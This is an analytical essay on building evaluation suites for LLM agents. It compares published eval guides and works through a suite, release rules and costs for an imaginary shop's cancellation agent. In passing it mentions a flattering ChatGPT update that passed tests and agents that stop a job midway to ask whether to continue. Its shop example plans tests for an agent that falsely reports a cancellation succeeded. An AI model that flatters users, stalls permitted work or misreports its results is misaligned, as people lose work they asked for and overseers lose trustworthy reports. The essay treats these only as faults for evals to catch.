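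*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) found that only 24.6% of the coding benchmarks it reviewed documented the devices used in the experiments. If one of the other 75.4% tested agents, readers cannot tell whether a small lead came from a better model or from more memory on the test machine.

A useful report of uncertainty can be short. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research, resampled its problems 10,000 times and recalculated the ranking each time. GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the resamples, and the two GPT-6 models stayed ahead of the other three in 94%. This calculation needs only each model's score on each problem. Miller asks evaluators to publish paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between models' scores. If they also release the results for each task, readers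 can compare any two models themselves.

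## What the published guides cover, and what a complete suite contains

A margin of error is useful only to a team that already has tasks, graders and a harness. By late 2026, several companies and public bodies had published guides to building these. The guides give detailed help with choosing tasks and checking LLM judges, but hardly any help deciding which results should stop a release.

### The guides and their readers

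Anthropic released *Demystifying evals for AI agents* in January 2026 for teams that build agents. The guide draws on the experience of Anthropic and its customers. One customer, Descript, makes a video-editing agent and tests whether it avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well. Descript began with manual grading and moved to LLM judges, which people recheck from time to time. Another customer, Bolt, started on evals when its agent was already widely used, and built its testing system in three months. These accounts show that product companies can build evals, but Anthropic doesn't report how much either product improved.

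Husain and Shankar wrote their answers on hamel.dev for engineers and product managers. They call the answers "sharp opinions about what works in most cases" and draw on their consulting and teaching. Some of their claims are strong for this kind of evidence. For example, Husain says that teams with their own tool for reading transcripts often work about ten times faster, but he gives no measurements.

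OpenAI addressed its 2025 article on contextual evals, with its broad framework, to business leaders.

Governments have mostly written for people who test models, including models that somebody else built. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March. The draft is for technical staff at developers, companies that use AI and outside evaluators. It draws on NIST's research and its work with leading American AI organisations. No final version seems to have followed, and an international guide published in July still cited the draft.

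In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University reviewed the draft practice by practice. They approved of its structure, which runs from setting objectives and choosing benchmarks to running tests, then to analysing and reporting results. They mainly objected that the draft concentrates on how often a model succeeds, with too little on whether it succeeds reliably. The draft treats the number of trials per task mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the researchers want repeated trials to be a basic requirement.

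The evidence for this advice came from testing 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only marginally. This is a good reason for teams to repeat their trials when they change models, though it doesn't show that doing so leads to better products.

The July guide, *Best Practice* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. The network wrote it for outside evaluators. The guide leaves out how to write an evaluation and how to interpret the results, so the online shop could follow all of its advice and still have no tasks of its own. It also leaves most questions about agents to other works, including the NIST draft and an academic guide for benchmark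 makers by Zhu and colleagues, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

Another NIST draft comes closer to what the shop needs. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, describes a four-stage method in the draft for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 6 October.

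The table compares three of the guides. "Procedure" means steps or numbers that a team could follow, and "principle" means an aim without them.

| Decision | Anthropic | hamel.dev | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Principle: separate new abilities from regressions | Principle: catch failures that matter to users | Procedure: state the reason for testing before choosing tests |
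| Construct | Principle: say what success means for the agent | Procedure: derive it from error analysis | Procedure: define the quality, its limits and its parts |
| Choice of tasks | Procedure: begin with manual checks, bug reports and support requests | Procedure: sample transcripts, then add confirmed failures | Procedure for choosing benchmarks, nothing on writing tasks |
| Reference solutions | Procedure: make one per task and run the graders on it | Principle: don't wait for them before reading outputs | Nothing |
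| Graders | Procedure for choosing them, principle for checking judges | Procedure: one kind of failure per judge, 100–200 expert labels | Principle: compare judges with people on a sample |
| Sample size | Procedure: 20–50 tasks at first, more later | Procedure: a number for each stage of the work | Principle: calculate it and weigh it against cost |
| Harness | Principle: imitate the real product and start each trial clean | Principle: record whole sessions | Procedure: small runs first, numbered versions, full logs |
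| Reading transcripts | Principle: read many, regularly | Procedure: about 100 at first, then 10–20 a week | Principle: look especially at failures and oddities |
| Thresholds for action | Principle: regression tests should nearly always pass | Principle: separate blocking faults from tolerable ones | Nothing |
| Cost | Principle: prefer code to models and people | Principle, with worked examples | Principle: try a small run first |
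| Ownership | Procedure: a central team for the software, product teams for the tasks | Procedure: one expert decides what is good | Nothing |
| Retirement | Principle: move mastered tasks to the regression set | Principle: run them less often or drop them | Nothing |

None of the three gives a procedure for setting thresholds, which the team with the groundedness score of 0.5 needed most. Husain and Shankar come closest on hamel.dev. They suggest sorting checks into those that should block a release and those whose failure the team can tolerate, then reporting a "pass-all" rate for each group. If 80 of 100 outputs pass every blocking check, the rate for that group is 80%, but the team still has to decide whether that is good enough.

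That number depends on what a failure costs a particular business, so no guide could supply it. A guide could still show a team how to use that cost to set a release rule, much as the published advice on judges shows how to use labels to calculate error rates.

### Two disagreements

Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes tests for a planned ability before the agent has it. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this on hamel.dev, but the companies they work with are in a different position from Anthropic. Anthropic often builds features that it hopes models will handle well in a few months, and it can use tests with a low pass rate to see quickly which of those features a new model can handle. The shop has less reason to write tests so far ahead, but it can still write some on the first day, since it already knows that the agent must cancel the right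 order.

The guides also differ on whether a trial can partly succeed. Anthropic advises teams to give partial credit, so that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund scores higher than one that fails immediately. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar recommend that every verdict be pass or fail, because reviewers using a scale from 1 to 5 disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose the middle when they are unsure.

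These positions are compatible if the team breaks a task into several pass-or-fail checks, as Husain and Shankar suggest. The support agent above passes two of three checks. The team can count passed checks to see whether the agent is improving, and require the agent to pass every check before release.

### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic sets out its advice in nine steps. A team starts early with a few dozen tasks, drawn from its manual checks and users' complaints. It writes each task clearly enough for two experts to agree on the verdict, adds a reference solution, and balances the set of tasks. It then builds a harness that resets the environment between trials, and chooses its graders. Once the suite is running, the team reads transcripts, watches for tests that have become too easy, and makes someone responsible for maintaining the suite.

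In its advice on graders, Anthropic suggests letting an LLM judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, because a judge that must always choose between pass and fail may invent a reason.

It is easy to overlook the need for a balanced set of tasks, with some where a behavior should occur and some where it shouldn't. Anthropic learned this when it built evals for web search in Claude.ai. The team wanted Claude to search for fresh information, such as the weather, but not for facts it already knew, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind of question would reward a model that searched every time, so the team wrote tasks of both kinds. Finding the right balance still took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the eval, and the team continues to add examples.

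If such a test has 40 questions that need a search and 10 that don't, a model that always searches scores 80%, which looks respectable. With 25 of each, it scores 50%. Reporting the two groups separately is clearer still, because the model then scores 100% on the questions that need a search and 0% on those that don't.

Husain and Shankar give similar advice on hamel.dev. To test whether a model admits that it lacks an answer, they recommend using roughly equal numbers of questions it can and can't answer. The shop's suite would be unbalanced in the same way if every customer in it wanted a cancellation and was entitled to one. An agent that cancelled any order a customer mentioned could do very well on that suite.

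### What the tools supply

A team doesn't have to write its harness from scratch. The International Network recommends frameworks such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore. These frameworks send tasks to models, handle errors, record the results and come with many published benchmarks. The AI Security Institute has also released an Engineering Playbook, which it mentions in its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

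Harbor is closer to what an agent needs. It runs each trial in a container, an isolated environment that the team can recreate for every trial. According to Anthropic, it can also spread trials across cloud providers and has a standard format for tasks and graders. Braintrust, LangSmith, Langfuse and Arize's Phoenix combine testing with monitoring of the live product. A company that must keep its data on its own servers can run Langfuse there.

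With any of these tools, the shop would still have to supply a copy of its order database, a cancellation function that is safe to test, and the tasks, and decide what counts as a good result. Anthropic advises choosing a framework quickly and putting the effort into tasks and graders, and notes that many teams start with simple scripts.

Ready-made graders, such as the one for factuality in Braintrust's library, can make this work look unnecessary. Husain and Shankar warn on hamel.dev that scores for general qualities such as helpfulness create false confidence, because they may not measure anything that matters to the product. They use such scores only to find transcripts worth reading. They also expect teams to fill other gaps themselves, since many tools are poor at grouping similar failures, and some make it hard to export transcripts in bulk or to write a reviewer's notes back.

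### A suite for the cancellation agent

The following example design is for an imaginary shop, with assumed prices and working times. Two people could finish the first version in a week, and the suite grows over several months as the shop finds new failures.

| Failure | Tasks in the first week | Tasks in the mature suite | Main source | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the wrong order, an extra one or none | 8 | 50 | Logs and support tickets | Code compares the database with the correct end state |
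| Reports success when the cancellation failed | 4 | 20 | Errors that a developer plants | Code checks the database, and an LLM judge reads the reply |
| Cancels an order that it should leave alone | 8 | 35 | Shop policy and logs | Code checks that no order changed |
| Doesn't ask which order the customer means | 4 | 15 | Logs | Code checks that nothing changed before the customer answered |
| Hands over to staff too late or without details | 0 | 10 | Records of past handovers | Code checks the handover record, and a person reads a sample |
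| Explains a refusal badly | 0 | 10 | Complaints | LLM judge |
| Total | 24 | 140 | | |

Both versions are balanced. The first-week suite has 12 tasks where the agent should try to cancel an order immediately and 12 where it should refuse or ask a question first. The mature suite has 70 of each, with handovers counted in the second group.

### The first week

The head of customer support first reads 30 transcripts and notes what went wrong. If the product has no transcripts yet, she and a developer use the agent themselves and record what it does. They then write the 24 tasks, store a correct end state for each, and check each other's work.

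The developer writes a script that resets a small test database, runs every task three times and saves the 72 transcripts. For four of the tasks, he makes the cancellation function return an error or respond slowly. The agent should then tell the customer the order is still open, or wait for confirmation.

Husain and Shankar recommend on hamel.dev that a team testing a tool such as the cancellation function check the choice of function, the order number, the response and the final order status separately. A technically valid call can still be wrong, for instance if the customer never approved the cancellation. If the shop stores each result, it can see at once whether the agent picked the wrong order or the function failed.

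Some failures appear only after several messages. An easy way to test for them is to give the agent the first part of a real conversation and grade what it does next. Husain and Shankar call this "N−1 testing" and find that it often works better than a fully invented conversation. It is less flexible because the earlier messages stay the same, even if a new version of the agent would have answered differently.

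In the first version, the developer reads all 72 transcripts himself instead of using an LLM judge. This takes about two and a half hours at two minutes each. He can judge the replies as he reads, and he may find faults in his tasks.

The whole job takes about 31 hours of work:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reading 30 transcripts | 1 |
| Writing 24 tasks at 30 minutes each | 12 |
| Two people reviewing every task for ten minutes | 8 |
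| Writing the script | 8 |
| Reading 72 trials | 2.4 |

### The mature version

Over the following months, the shop adds a task for each serious failure it confirms in real use. It also replaces some of the fixed conversations with a second model that plays the customer, as τ-bench does. The simulated customer can answer when the agent asks which of two lamps to cancel, so code can check that the agent waited for the answer and then cancelled the right lamp.

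The shop adds LLM judges only for the two failures that code handles badly. A program that searched replies for the word "cancelled" would wrongly flag "Your order could not be cancelled". The head of support labels 150 replies for each judge, and the shop measures each judge's error rate before relying on its verdicts.

She also decides what counts as a good answer. The developer owns the harness and the code graders, support staff suggest new tasks, and the product manager decides whether to release.

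The suite runs 105 tasks three times each. It runs the other 35, in which the agent should leave an order alone, five times each because an unwanted cancellation is the most serious failure in the suite. That makes 105 × 3 + 35 × 5 = 490 trials.

The shop holds back 35 of the 140 tasks while it edits the prompt. This follows the International Network's suggestion to reserve 20–30% of the items for the final evaluation, though the Network adds that the number of items in each part usually matters more than the percentage.

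The shop can't afford to run everything after every edit, so it divides the work:

| When | What runs |
|---|---|
| After every change to the prompt or code | 40 core tasks, once each, with code graders only |
| Before a release or a change of model | All 490 trials, on both the old and new versions |
| Every night | Both judges, on 100 real conversations |
| Every week | The head of support reads 15 real transcripts |

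The nightly and weekly checks are meant to catch failures that no task covers. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar recommend adding examples of any new kind of failure to the set that runs during development, so that a later change can't bring it back unnoticed.

### What blocks a release

The product manager needs rules she can apply without debating each score. The first rule is to block a release if the agent cancels any order it should have left alone, or if a person confirms that the agent falsely reported a success. The release stays blocked until somebody fixes the cause, shows that the task was faulty, or records a reason for going ahead.

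This rule becomes stricter as the suite grows, even if nobody changes its wording. Suppose every trial has the same chance of an unwanted cancellation, independently of the others:

chance that the rule stops the release = 1 − (1 − error rate)^number of trials

| True error rate | First week, 72 trials | Mature suite, 490 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 52% | 99% |
| 1 in 500 | 13% | 63% |

An agent that wrongly cancels one order in 100 has almost an even chance of passing the first week's suite. The mature suite would nearly always stop that agent, and would usually stop one that makes the mistake once in 500 trials.

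Whether that is too strict depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose the shop handles 3,000 cancellation requests a month and spends $15 fixing each error. An error rate of 1 in 100 costs $450 a month, and 1 in 500 costs $90. The shop might accept $90 if the old version was no better. The real cost may be lower, because the suite's tasks are probably harder than ordinary requests, or higher, because the $15 leaves out lost sales from customers who never come back.

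The shop can prevent some of these mistakes. Its cancellation function can block the cancellation of any order that has already shipped or that belongs to another customer, whatever the agent requests. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar call such a check a guardrail. It works before the harm occurs, while an eval usually measures quality afterwards. The suite can still count how often the guardrail blocks the agent, because each attempt wastes the customer's time.

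A second rule covers the 50 tasks on choosing the right order and stops a release if the agent fails any of them in at least two of three trials. If the agent succeeds in 99% of trials, with independent failures, this rule will stop a release by bad luck about 1.5% of the time. If its success rate has fallen to 90%, the rule will stop the release about three times in four. Real failures tend to cluster in particular tasks, which makes the rule more likely to catch them.

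A low score for the clarity of refusals doesn't block a release, but the shop reports the score separately and looks into any large drop. Tasks for abilities the agent doesn't have yet, such as cancelling part of an order, don't count towards either rule.

### What it costs to run

The computing cost of one run is:

cost = trials × cost per conversation + judgments × cost per judgment

If the agent reads 30,000 tokens and writes 2,000 during a conversation, at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, it costs $0.03 + $0.01 = $0.04. The model that plays the customer adds a cent, and each judgment costs two cents because the shop uses a stronger model as the judge. The two judges together cover 30 tasks, so they make 90 judgments in a full run.

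| Work | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First week, one run without a simulated customer | 72 × $0.04 | $2.88 |
| Core tasks, 100 changes a month | 100 × 40 × $0.05 | $200 a month |
| Full suite on two versions, four releases a month | 4 × 2 × (490 × $0.05 + 90 × $0.02) | $210 a month |
| Two judges on 100 conversations a night | 30 × 100 × 2 × $0.02 | $120 a month |

The mature suite therefore costs about $530 a month in computing and more than that in staff time. If the team reads 100 transcripts after each full run and 15 more each week, and the developer spends four hours a month on maintenance, the work takes about 19 hours a month, or roughly $1,160 at $60 an hour.

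Building the mature suite also takes mostly people's time. Writing 140 tasks takes 70 hours and reviewing them another 47, at the same rates as the first week. Labelling 300 replies for the judges takes ten hours. These 127 hours are worth about $7,600, though the shop can spread them over many months.

If the shop used a model that was ten times the price, computing would cost about $5,300 a month, far more than the staff time. Husain and Shankar suggest on hamel.dev that a team decide how often to run each eval by weighing its cost, whether it still finds failures, and how much harm a missed failure would cause.

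Their examples show how these considerations interact. If every output passes an expensive judge of general answer quality, they would run that judge only every two weeks or retire it. But they would run an equally expensive judge that checks whether a legal assistant disclosed confidential information before each release, even if it had never found a failure.

The shop could also try a smaller model as its judge and measure how much accuracy it loses against the head of support's labels, but the judges account for only about a quarter of the computing bill. The shop could save more by running the core tasks once each working day instead of after every change. This would reduce 100 runs a month to about 20 and save $1,600 at the higher price. When a test failed, though, the developer would have to work out which of the day's changes caused it.

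## Why the guidance lags: six explanations compared

The guides available by late 2026 are detailed enough to plan a suite for the shop, but most appeared several years after companies began selling products built on language models. The guides still don't show a team how to turn results into a release rule. The lag has six plausible explanations. Several may be true at once, and they call for different remedies. A worked example would help a team that can't find one, but would do little for a team whose managers doubt that evals are worth the time.

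### Each product needs its own definition of good

General advice may not help with the hardest part of the work, which is deciding what a good result is for a particular product. Most of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed found this difficult. One, who worked on filtering media content, said that a list of forbidden words doesn't work for a music catalogue because lyrics contain every word on the list, and the list would also block one artist's name.

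For another product, searching for a list of words worked very well. *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026), a product management blog post, describes how Teresa Torres tested an AI coach for people who interview customers. The coach sometimes suggested vague questions, such as one about a typical morning routine, instead of questions about what the customer had done. Torres knew that vague questions tend to contain words like "usually" and "typically". A short piece of code that searched for such words caught nearly everything a human reviewer caught. Husain remarked that an engineer without her experience would have built a slower and less reliable LLM judge.

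No general guide could have given Torres that list, but a guide can teach people to look for such a list. In O'Reilly's *Evals Are NOT All You Need*, Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam break the decision into steps. A team collects 10 to 50 realistic requests with good answers, chooses the qualities that matter, and describes what excellent, adequate and poor replies look like for each. Teams can follow the same steps for a support agent, whose helpful replies are short and solve the problem, and for a legal assistant, whose helpful replies are thorough.

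Experts may still disagree about quality. In *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, the chief executive of AgentOps, a start-up that raised money to sell evals, gives the example of a company that makes an AI video editor. The company would need experienced editors to rank its results, and he expects them to disagree about what quality means. But Descript, which also makes a video-editing agent, agreed on three criteria, so the problem can sometimes be solved.

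In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, Andrew Ng (2025) proposes checking an eval by comparing its scores for two systems with a skilled human's judgment. If the judge finds system A significantly better than system B, A should score significantly higher. If the two perform about equally well, their scores should be similar. When the scores break either rule, Ng considers the eval faulty and advises the team to change it.

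The shop could apply this by asking the head of support to compare two versions of the agent without knowing which is which, and then checking whether the suite ranks them the same way. OpenAI's tests of the flattering ChatGPT update would have failed this check, since the update did well on them but OpenAI soon judged it worse than the old version.

Ng's criterion requires a judge the team can trust, and it compares versions without establishing whether either is good enough to release. It also needs more than the five or so tasks Ng suggests starting with. If two versions each have an 80% chance of passing any task, their scores on five tasks will differ about two times in three by chance alone. Ng presents such small evals as a complement to human review, to be improved over time, and they are adequate for that.

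The differences between products therefore explain why nobody can give the shop a finished evaluation suite, but they are a poor explanation for the shortage of instruction on building one.

### Companies keep good tests private

A company that publishes a test risks spoiling it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, and may also give away something valuable. The chief executive of AgentOps reports asking a friend at a well-known AI voice company about a start-up that claimed to provide that company's evals. The friend replied that the company didn't buy evals from anyone, because they were "too core to our product experience to outsource". A company that won't let a supplier write its tests is unlikely to give them to competitors, though this is an anecdote about an unnamed company and concerns buying tests, not publishing them.

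Anthropic says that when a stronger model comes out, teams with evals can adopt it in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Anthropic gives no data for this comparison and benefits when customers adopt its new models quickly, but the claim is plausible.

Tests can also be valuable as training material. If code can reliably check the result of a task, a company can use that check as a reward signal. Chaves's *Are evals dead?* gives this as one reason AI companies have improved their models so much at programming. A business that could sell its tasks and graders for training has a reason not to publish them. It is hard to know how often this happens, because companies rarely announce which tests they withhold.

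Replit, which makes a programming agent, is one exception. It published ViBench, a benchmark that Anthropic describes as scoring whether the apps a model generates work. But a company can publish one test for publicity and keep the rest private. Public benchmarks often serve marketing purposes, according to Summify's *The Great Evals Debate* (2025), which summarizes a December 2025 debate about evals between Ankur Goyal, the chief executive of Braintrust, and Malte Ubl of the software company Vercel.

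A company can keep its tasks secret and still publish its methods. Rechat did not publish its hundreds of tests, but Husain's account of how the team wrote them became a widely recommended tutorial. The shop would also lose little by publishing some of its tasks, since few AI companies would train a model to cancel orders in one shop's database.

But a description of a method leaves out details that a complete example would contain. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) told them that he still didn't have a great feel for how to tell whether a system prompt change had improved a product. Cat Wu replied that her team starts with outside evals it trusts and adds a larger set of its own. It also writes evals for model habits that annoy users, such as telling them to go to sleep, or stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue.

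Other teams can learn from this what kinds of behaviour to test, but they would still have to work out how to set up a conversation in which the agent might stop too early, and how a grader should tell an unnecessary question from a sensible one. Secrecy therefore helps explain why newcomers have few complete suites to study.

### Researchers are rewarded for new benchmarks

Academics may gain more from publishing a new benchmark than from maintaining an old one or advising product teams, which may be why universities have not filled the gap. The most direct evidence comes from research by Zhou and colleagues on people who evaluated text-generation systems before the boom in language models. As van der Maden and colleagues report it, 77% evaluated their systems mainly to present results in academic papers, not to decide whether to deploy them. Zhou and colleagues argued that this encouraged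 people to use familiar measures even when others suited the system better.

That figure calls for caution. The study surveyed only 61 people, most of them academics, so it isn't surprising that they were writing papers. The number also comes second-hand from an article that misquotes two figures from the Microsoft study. And it is about why people run evaluations, which is only indirect evidence of what universities and conferences reward.

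Benchmarks do seem to be poorly maintained. Wei used a test called Natural Questions for a long time, but stopped when GPT-4 became so good at it that an answer marked wrong was more likely to show a mistake in the answer key. For a researcher with other benchmarks available, switching is much less work than correcting thousands of answers, but it leaves the faults for the next user.

However, researchers have produced some of the most practical advice on evals. Shankar and colleagues studied how people's criteria change during grading, and Bowyer and colleagues worked out which margins of error suit small tests. Kapoor's team repaired CORE-Bench after agents became too capable for its graders. Better incentives might produce more work like this, but they would not fully solve a product team's problem. Advising the shop requires its logs, its policies and time with its support staff, and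 a university researcher may have none of these.

### Models change faster than the advice

Some good advice has gone out of date within a couple of years. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar told Willison that the Claude Code team had cut its system prompt by 80% for Anthropic's newest models. The older models still get the full prompt. Earlier models had needed many examples, but the newer ones did better without them. The team also removed many prohibitions because they could conflict with users' requests. Willison was surprised, since giving a model examples had been one of his main tips.

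This could affect advice on evals too. Husain and Shankar recommend putting some of an expert's labelled outputs into an LLM judge's prompt. The Claude Code team's experience doesn't show that they are wrong, because examples held Claude back partly by being less creative than its own ideas, whereas a judge is supposed to copy the expert's standard. A team that switches to a new judge can test the prompt with and without examples and compare both sets of verdicts with held-out labels.

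Recommendations of specific benchmarks go out of date quickly. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. Prices also change. In an earlier letter, *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, Ng calculated that testing 20 ideas in a day on 1,000 examples each would cost $200, assuming 1,000 tokens per example and $10 per million tokens. The same tests would cost $20 at $1 per million, the price assumed for the tokens that the shop's agent reads.

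Advice on how to find and count failures has hardly changed, unlike advice tied to a model, a benchmark or a price, which tends to expire. In March 2024, Husain told readers to study their transcripts, and Anthropic gave the same advice in 2026. Comparing an LLM judge with human labels is still standard practice, and τ-bench's 2024 method of checking the database is still sound.

Rapid change can't explain why so many teams had trouble finding the basic method, because that method has been stable since at least 2024. It does make a suite more work to maintain. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* tells teams to add new tasks from their monitoring as old ones become too easy. Steve points out that an outdated suite gives no obvious sign of failure, because it keeps producing scores after they have lost their meaning.

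### Sellers write much of the advice

Most of the practical advice on evals comes from people who earn money from courses, software or models. Husain and Shankar now also have a book on sale, *Evals for AI Engineers*, published in October 2026. The table lists the main advisers' financial interests and a claim by each that supports their business.

| Adviser | Commercial interest | Claim that suits the interest |
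|---|---|---|
| Husain and Shankar | Consulting, a paid course and a book | Error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time in their projects |
| Ng | Courses, including one on evals made with Khan, who works for the software company Arize | A disciplined evals process is the best predictor of how fast a team improves an agent |
| Braintrust | Evaluation software | "The future is evals" |
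| LangChain | Software for monitoring and evals | Companies monitor their agents much more often than they test them |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Models | Companies should write evals, which also make it easier to adopt new models |

These claims may still be true, but sellers may emphasise what they can sell. Steve read several comparisons of evaluation tools, each written by a company that sells one of them, and each company concluded that its own product was the best. He argues that software companies can't supply the things that matter most, which are a set of tasks that reflects real use and someone who knows the subject well enough to recognise the failures. A visitor to a conference for AI engineers wrote in *Coding Agents Are Hot* that everyone had been selling vector databases the year before, and that evals were now "the rage".

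The chief executive of AgentOps makes a harsher accusation. He says eval companies publish guides and courses to persuade readers that the work is complicated, then sell them software that they use only for logging. LangChain's survey is consistent with this claim, since more respondents had monitoring than test sets. But a team may install logging first because it is easier, so the survey is not evidence that anyone misled them.

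Sellers also have little reason to publish cases in which evals made no difference. Even the published accounts of Descript, Bolt and Rechat don't show how much better the products became. A reader who wants to know when evals are not worth building will find very little evidence.

People with a commercial interest can still write good guidance. Husain and Shankar's answers on hamel.dev are free and more detailed than most other guides, and they advise against the ready-made scores that many software companies promote. Chaves, whose company LangWatch sells evaluation software, agrees that such scores are useless. A profitable market for advice should also lead people to produce more of it. Commercial interests therefore explain gaps and exaggerations in the guidance better than they explain a shortage.

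### The dispute of September 2025

The remaining explanation is that people agree about evals less than they seem to. If successful teams rely on daily use and judgment, they have less reason to develop a formal method or write one down.

This view had supporters before it attracted much attention. *Stop overbuilding evals* (April 2025), by an engineer with 12 years' experience in search software, advises teams to release changes to real users early, with a switch to turn each one off, to read the results, and to add measurements later.

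An argument about evals spread on Twitter over a weekend in early September, according to *Any model in your CLI* in the newsletter Ben's Bites. Ankur Goyal had written a post for Braintrust saying that A/B tests were no longer enough to improve AI products. Raindrop, which sells software that monitors agents, took this as an attack and responded in *Thoughts on Evals*.

Raindrop argues that a test set mostly contains failures the team already knows about, while users keep asking for things nobody imagined. It quotes a Replit engineer who wrote that such a set will "constantly lag behind" what users do. With monitoring, a company can send 1% of its users to a new model and see whether they become more frustrated. Raindrop admits that it has an incentive to believe this. It also says that it needs evals to change its own product without breaking it, and it recommends keeping about 100 test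 cases for known problems.

The post from AgentOps is more hostile, arguing that most AI teams need logging, quality assurance and taste instead of evals. Yet its own example is an eval. A consumer goods company wanted to know whether simulated shoppers would answer questions about new products as real people do. The post proposes giving both groups the same survey and using a chi-squared test to estimate whether their answers differ by more than chance would explain.

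This design sensibly applies a stated rule to measure a stated quality, but it is incomplete. The test could miss a large difference if it had few respondents, and it would detect a trivial one if it had very many. The company would still have to decide how large a difference it could accept. The author's real objection is to buying evals from people who don't know the product, and Husain and Shankar would largely agree.

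### Do teams without evals evaluate anyway?

Shankar responded on her website with *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*. As the newsletter Ben's Bites summarises it, experts who regularly use their own product and update it based on their impressions are doing evals. The newsletter compares saying "we don't do evals" to claiming that a science-fiction film has no computer-generated images.

Claude Code is the best available test of her reply, because it was the main example of a successful product without evals. A speaker in *The truth about Claude Code's evals* (2025) insisted that the Claude Code team did evaluate, but could only say that the team was "probably" systematic about studying errors. Anthropic has since confirmed that the team added evals, and by July 2026 it was running several suites.

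Wu told Willison that a new feature must reach set levels of active users and retention inside Anthropic before the company releases it to the public. Anthropic doesn't say when it added its first evals, so the claim that Claude Code had none may once have been true, but it was certainly out of date by 2026.

Shankar's reply is hard to test as a claim about teams in general. If using a product and forming an impression counts as an eval, every team that looks at its own work has evals, and no evidence could prove her wrong. Ankur Goyal uses the word just as broadly. Aakash quotes him in *Evals are the new PRD* as saying that "vibe checks are a form of eval". Raindrop has counted at least six meanings of the word, and Reganti and Badam no longer want to use it.

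Chaves asks the more useful question of whether a team should write its evals down. Anthropic's definition requires grading rules, so a designer who tries the product every morning is not yet running evals. She would be if she recorded what she tried and what would count as a failure. Researchers could compare similar teams with and without written tests by counting the faults that reach customers.

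Chaves also explains why programming agents might manage without written tests for longer than other products. Their makers use them all day, developers complain loudly and in detail, and a user can usually correct a mistake before it does harm. AI companies have trained their models especially well for programming. The shop has few of these advantages. Its staff don't cancel their own lamp orders every day, and a customer may notice a wrong cancellation only when the order fails to arrive.

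Even under good conditions, daily use can miss serious faults. Trials by Anthropic's staff, for example, did not reveal the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. Spotify has enough users to rely on live experiments alone, but its *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends using evals first to find the best candidates, then testing those on real users.

The dispute was therefore mostly about how much testing to do before release and who should design it, rather than whether to test at all. It still matters for guidance, because two people who both support evals can give a new team opposite advice about what to do first.

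Teams may also agree that evals matter without letting the results affect what they do. Steve says it is now uncommon to find a serious AI product without a suite, but very common to find a suite that has never influenced a decision. His first claim is hard to reconcile with Yaron's survey from the same summer, in which only 27% of respondents had a test set. Steve suggests that teams with a suite try to name the last decision that changed because of an eval, which is a good check.

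### Comparing the cases

The six explanations make different predictions about who can define quality, what becomes public and what other teams can reuse.

| Case | Who decided what was good | What is public | What another team could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican drawings | Willison, by eye, and later Castillo's LLM judge | The prompt, many drawings and Castillo's results | The prompt, and Castillo's way of separating difficulty from special training |
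| Food assistance | Guarino, from years of work on SNAP | 25 tasks with their grading rules | The tasks, once updated, and the order in which he worked |
| Rechat's assistant | Rechat's team and Husain, from transcripts | The method and some simplified tests | The three levels of testing |
| ChatGPT update | OpenAI's written rules, its testers and users' ratings | Two accounts of what went wrong | A list of faults to test for, but no tests |
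| SWE-bench Verified | The original programmers' tests, then 93 reviewers | The tasks, the tests and the 2024 ratings | The harness and the review procedure |
| Claude Code | Staff and users at first, then also evals | Accounts of its faults and of how the team works | The habit of turning complaints into evals |

The cases support the view that quality depends on the product. Guarino's tasks are useful to someone testing food-assistance advice and almost useless to an estate agent. But both could copy his method, which also supports the objection that the method can be taught.

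The six cases partly support secrecy as an explanation. Rechat and Anthropic described their methods but kept most of their tests private. Publication damaged SWE-bench Verified, whose scores companies used to advertise their models. It hasn't obviously damaged Guarino's tasks, and Castillo found no clear sign that companies had trained specially for the pelican test. The danger of publishing a test seems to grow with the prestige of a high score, so most product teams could share more than they do. But we know about these cases only because someone wrote about them, so they can't show how many good suites remain hidden.

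Rapid change clearly shortened the life of SWE-bench Verified. It had less effect on Guarino's tasks, which go out of date mainly when the benefit rules change.

The cases can't be used to test the explanation about researchers' rewards, because none of them includes information about the careers of people who maintained a benchmark or wrote a new one. OpenAI repaired a benchmark that academics had created, but this isn't good evidence for the explanation, because OpenAI needed the repair for its own risk assessments and academics repaired another benchmark, CORE-Bench.

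They also cannot isolate the effect of commercial interests. Guarino, who had no evaluation software to sell, published complete tasks, while Husain, a paid consultant, published mostly a method. But the Rechat tests belonged to a client, which would explain the difference just as well.

The view that teams can succeed without formal tests is also untested, because none of the cases compares the same product with and without an evaluation suite. Claude Code's early success may have owed more to the model than to how the team tested the product.

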